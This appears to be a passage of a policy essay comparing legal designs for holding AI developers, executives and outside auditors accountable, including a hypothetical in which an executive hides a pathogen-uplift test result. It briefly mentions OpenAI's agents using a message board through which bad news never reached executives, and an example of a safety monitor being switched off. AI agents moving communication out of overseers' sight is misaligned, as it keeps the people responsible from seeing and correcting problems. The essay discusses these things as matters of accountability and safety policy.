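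A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar has harsher penalties but a different purpose. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders proposes 20 year prison sentence for AI devs* reports that people who broke the bill's bans on advanced AI development could face up to 20 years in prison. The offence would be building a banned system, even if the developer had truthfully warned everyone that it was dangerous. Lying about the safety of a permitted system would have to be prosecuted under some other law.

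Executives can already be sued personally. Florida's attorney general has sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to the law firm Dickinson Wright's article *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). The state is relying on consumer protection law and wants a court to stop OpenAI from, among other things, advertising ChatGPT as safe, accurate or reliable. Such an order would restrict future claims, which is very different from imprisoning someone for a past one.

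A more serious problem with Tsetis's proposal is that punishing executives for what they know gives them a reason not to find out. A chief executive could ask for one-page summaries and let staff guess which results to leave out. American courts can treat people as knowing a fact if they strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided confirming it, but prosecutors have to prove the suspicion. Executives may also suspect nothing because bad news never reaches them, as with the message board used by OpenAI's agents. Martin Petrin, a professor of corporate law, warns in *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (Petrin, 2026) that an AI system may cause harm without anyone at the company having the knowledge or intent that an offence requires.

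### Outside experts who acted in good faith

An outside auditor usually has far less money than the developer and earns a fee that is tiny compared with the harm a frontier model might do. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors may therefore sensibly refuse to examine the riskiest systems, which most need an independent check. The developer might also sue the auditor if an honest but critical report lowered its share price.

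Liability could also drive away the auditors most able to pay compensation, because a large accountancy firm has more to lose from a ruinous claim than a small specialist with few assets. The developer may then end up with an auditor that could not compensate anyone.

Brundage and colleagues recommend a safe harbour that would protect auditors and safety researchers who act in good faith, follow established good practice, disclose problems responsibly, and do not copy or misuse sensitive information. Anyone who relied on it in a dispute would have to show that they had met these conditions. It would also stop developers from suspending the accounts of researchers who test their products responsibly. A developer could promise much of this by contract without waiting for a new law.

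The same paper proposes an accreditation programme. Its basic level would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and auditors could add endorsements in specialities such as cybersecurity or biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do technical work in a limited role. A body modelled on the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, would set standards and could fine auditors or revoke their accreditation. Many of its board members would come from outside the AI and audit industries, to limit the influence of both.

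This body might check an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and asking them to repeat the work. If the second auditor finds a serious fault that the first missed, the regulator learns something about the first auditor's competence without waiting for a disaster.

A safe harbour based on established practice would protect carelessness if the whole profession shared it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs lacked one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. If the law had protected every tug owner who followed industry custom, this owner would have escaped liability and others would have had less reason to buy radios.

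Frontier AI auditing is so new that its customs may be no better. An auditor who follows a sensible voluntary standard already has some protection. Kierans and colleagues argue that American courts can use such standards, including the federal government's AI Risk Management Framework, to help decide what reasonable care requires. A safe harbour would make that protection more certain, but it is worth creating only if its conditions are demanding and the regulator keeps updating them.

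The auditor's safe harbour should leave the developer's liability intact. Brundage and colleagues warn against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm that the audit was supposed to cover. They think that giving developers broad protection from liability in return for a shallow audit by unqualified people would leave almost everyone worse off.

### Companies, whoever was at fault

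The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, would make the developer pay without asking who made the mistake. Its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill for legislatures to adapt. A frontier developer would be strictly liable if its model caused catastrophic harm, which means any of the following in a single event or over 12 months:

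- at least 100 deaths
- serious injuries to at least 500 people
- at least $1 billion in property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

Victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless or that the model had a defect. The institute argues that proving either would be impossible when only the company has access to the evidence about design, training and safety decisions. The developer could not defend itself by saying that the model acted on its own.

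The bill covers only companies that train or control models above a computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If several developers contributed to the harm, victims could recover the full amount from any of them, and the developers would divide the cost in proportion to their contributions. Businesses that use the model would be exempt from this liability, and any contract requiring them to cover the developer's losses would be void. Dickinson Wright reports that one big provider's terms already make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

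The thresholds would produce some odd results. If an attack killed 100 people, their families could recover damages without proving fault. If it killed 99, injured a few dozen and met none of the other conditions, the families would have to rely on ordinary law.

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains, however, that a developer can already be liable under ordinary law if its carelessness leads to injury or property damage. An American court might also class frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like storing explosives in a city, and impose strict liability without a new statute. But courts rarely class new activities this way, and they usually stop applying strict liability to a dangerous object once its maker has sold it.

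Petrin gives a different reason for holding companies liable. The law often holds a company responsible for a wrong only after finding a person in it who did wrong, which may be impossible when the harm results from many small decisions and an unpredictable system. Suppose one engineer knows a filter misses certain requests, and another knows the monitor behind it is switched off. Neither knows that the model is unprotected, but the company has both pieces of information. Some American courts have combined employees' knowledge in this way.

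Petrin would give companies a duty to use AI safely, which they could breach even if no individual had made a mistake. Managers would mainly be responsible for maintaining sound systems and controls, and he thinks their personal fault may eventually matter very little. He doubts that strict liability suits AI in general, because the risk varies so much between uses, but accepts that it may suit some narrow uses. The institute's bill partly addresses his concern by covering only the most powerful models and the largest harms.

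Company liability has two limits that would remain even if a legislature adopted the bill. The first is that a company too can be judgment proof, if it causes more harm than it is worth. Partly for this reason, Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over liability if they could have only one.

The other limit is causation, because victims would still have to show that the model caused their injuries. This could be hard if an attacker used three companies' models and a textbook, or if nobody found out that the attacker had used AI.

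Several bills in Congress would also make it easier to sue developers. The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, which would let people bring product liability claims over them (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a "CLAIM Act" to help third parties sue over harm done by AI agents (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). At a Senate hearing in September, Hawley argued that developers should meet the same standard as every other manufacturer (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). But his party and the White House have generally preferred voluntary commitments.

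### Five ways to design the rules

Legislators could turn these ideas into law in many ways. The table compares five simplified designs.

| Design | What leads to a penalty or payment | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Licence with professional discipline | Incompetent, careless or dishonest work, even if it harms nobody | The signatory, through a fine or the loss of the licence |
| Negligence liability with a cap and compulsory insurance | Careless work that causes harm | The signatory's insurer, up to the cap |
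| Conditional safe harbour | Harm caused by a negligent signatory who did not meet the conditions | The signatory and any insurer |
| Executive certification | A statement that the executive knew was false | The executive, through a fine or prison |
| Company liability with a named but protected lead assessor | Harm caused by the model, however careful the company was | The company and its insurers; the assessor only for dishonesty |

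A licence would appeal most to people who want to make a career of auditing, and losing it would hurt them most. Brundage and colleagues suggest recruiting academics, who often have the technical skills and might welcome the extra income. A researcher with a well-paid job at a developer might not bother to qualify. The obvious way to cheat would be to sign unlicensed specialists' work without examining it. Engineering boards forbid this through the rule on responsible charge, and an AI licensing board would need a similar rule.

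The American nuclear industry offers a precedent for capped negligence liability. Kierans and colleagues report that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits liability for a reactor accident to the maximum insurance available to the industry. This gives victims a reliable source of money, but the damage can exceed the cap.

Most experts would probably accept capped liability if the developer's fee covered the insurance premium, but insurers might be less willing to cover them. Brundage and colleagues think insurance is better suited to the everyday risks of using AI than to the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. If no insurer offered a policy, nobody could legally sign, and the government might have to provide cover, as the British government did for fire assessors. Experts could also try to avoid liability by signing statements so narrow that a claimant could never show they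 were false.

A safe harbour would attract the widest range of experts, including careful firms with a lot to lose. It would also attract people who are good at paperwork, and an auditor could complete every required form but avoid an awkward question because it wasn't on the list. Developers would have a reason to lobby for easy conditions. One useful condition would require the auditor to ask the developer in writing for any evidence against the safety claim and to report whether the developer provided it.

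Since 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required the chief executives and chief financial officers of companies listed in the United States to certify their financial reports. Knowingly certifying a false report can bring up to 10 years in prison, or 20 if the offence was wilful. Listed companies still find chief executives, so an equivalent rule for AI would be unlikely to leave these jobs empty. An executive who suspected that staff were hiding bad news might refuse to sign, which would be a useful warning.

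Executives could protect themselves by making subordinates certify everything first, then saying they had relied on them. The first chief executive to stand trial under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act was Richard Scrushy, of the healthcare company HealthSouth. All five of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in an accounting fraud, but he said they had hidden it from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. A vague certificate, such as "Our safeguards are appropriate", would make this defence even easier because it is mostly an opinion. Emails could disprove a factual claim such as "I have given the assessor every test result I know of that contradicts this claim".

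Under company liability with a protected assessor, a named person would lead the assessment, sign it and answer questions about it in public, but would not owe damages for an honest mistake. Many experts who would refuse unlimited liability would probably accept these terms. The developer might still pick an agreeable assessor, but it would have less reason to because it would have to pay for the harm if the assessment was wrong. It would lose that incentive to choose carefully if it was close to bankruptcy, or if it could put the model in a subsidiary that owns almost nothing. The law would therefore have to make the parent company liable too.

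### When an executive hides a test result

Suppose a developer hires an outside expert to find out whether a new model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. She tests it for six weeks and asks the developer in writing for every relevant internal result. She then signs this statement: "Assuming the developer has given me all its relevant results, I found no evidence that the model gives substantial help."

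One of the developer's employees had already found such evidence. A cheap round of extra training, of a kind any customer could buy, doubled the model's score on an important test. The executive in charge of the release read the employee's report and told staff not to send it to the expert. The developer released the model, and a group then bought the extra training and used the model to make a pathogen that killed 150 people and caused $2 billion in harm.

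The table shows what would probably happen if investigators found the executive's email, assuming victims can also sue the company under ordinary negligence law.

| Design | The expert | The executive | The victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence with professional discipline | The board clears her | The board has no power over him unless his job requires a licence | The board pays them nothing; they have to sue the company |
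| Negligence liability with a cap and compulsory insurance | She was not negligent, but her insurer may pay for a long defence | The scheme does not cover him because he did not sign | Her policy pays them nothing; they have to sue the company |
| Conditional safe harbour | She is protected once she shows that she met the conditions | He has no protection and faces no new penalty | They have to sue the company |
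| Executive certification | She faces no penalty | He could go to prison if he certified that she had every result | They get no direct payment, but the false certificate helps them sue |
| Company liability with a named but protected lead assessor | She has to explain her work in public | He faces no direct penalty | The company owes them $2 billion |

The expert should avoid punishment under all five designs because she asked for the evidence and stated her assumption. For her, the designs differ mainly in how long it would take to clear her name. The Brazilian engineers charged over the Brumadinho dam have been defendants for years without a verdict, so a rule that let a court dismiss the claim against her within months would be valuable. Her written request for the results would be her best evidence under any design.

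Only executive certification directly punishes the person who hid the result. Under company liability, he might still face a claim from shareholders, who could sue on the company's behalf to recover some of the $2 billion. Petrin explains that under the law of Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, directors and officers can be liable if they consciously fail to monitor risks. Such claims are hard to win, though courts have become more open to them when the risk is central to the business. An email ordering staff to hide a safety test would considerably strengthen the shareholders' case.

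Now suppose nobody finds the email. Prosecutors would have no case over the certificate, and victims would struggle to prove negligence. Strict company liability would still compensate them, which is its greatest advantage. But because they wouldn't need the email to win, their lawyers would have less reason to look for it. The company could pay, the executive could keep his job, and other developers might never learn that extra training had made the model more dangerous. A legislature that adopted strict liability would also need to give somebody the power to investigate the cause.

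The employee who wrote the hidden report could disclose it. Brundage and colleagues suggest bounties for whistleblowers who reveal that a company has deceived its auditors or left out something important. A licence might also help if it required the employee to report a danger that managers had suppressed, because the employee could then tell the executive that staying silent would put the licence at risk. Without a bounty or a licence, none of the five designs gives the employee much reason to speak up, and the executive controls the employee's pay.

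The results change if the expert never asked for the developer's internal tests. A licensing board could discipline her for that. She would probably lose the safe harbour if it required her to ask for contrary evidence. But a negligence claim against her might still fail, because victims would have to show that asking would have prevented the harm, and the executive might have lied to her. As a protected lead assessor, she would lose only her reputation. Company liability is therefore much safer when combined with accreditation, which lets a regulator remove careless assessors whom victims can't sue.

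A middle manager might instead have held back the report, so that the executive never saw it. The executive's certificate would then be wrong but not knowingly false, so signing it would not have been a crime. The company would still have to pay under strict liability. Lawmakers could try to close this gap in personal liability by making every manager who handles test results certify them too. That would make it easier to find whoever hid the report, but it would also let each manager assume that someone else had checked, as the organisations behind the Nimrod safety case did.
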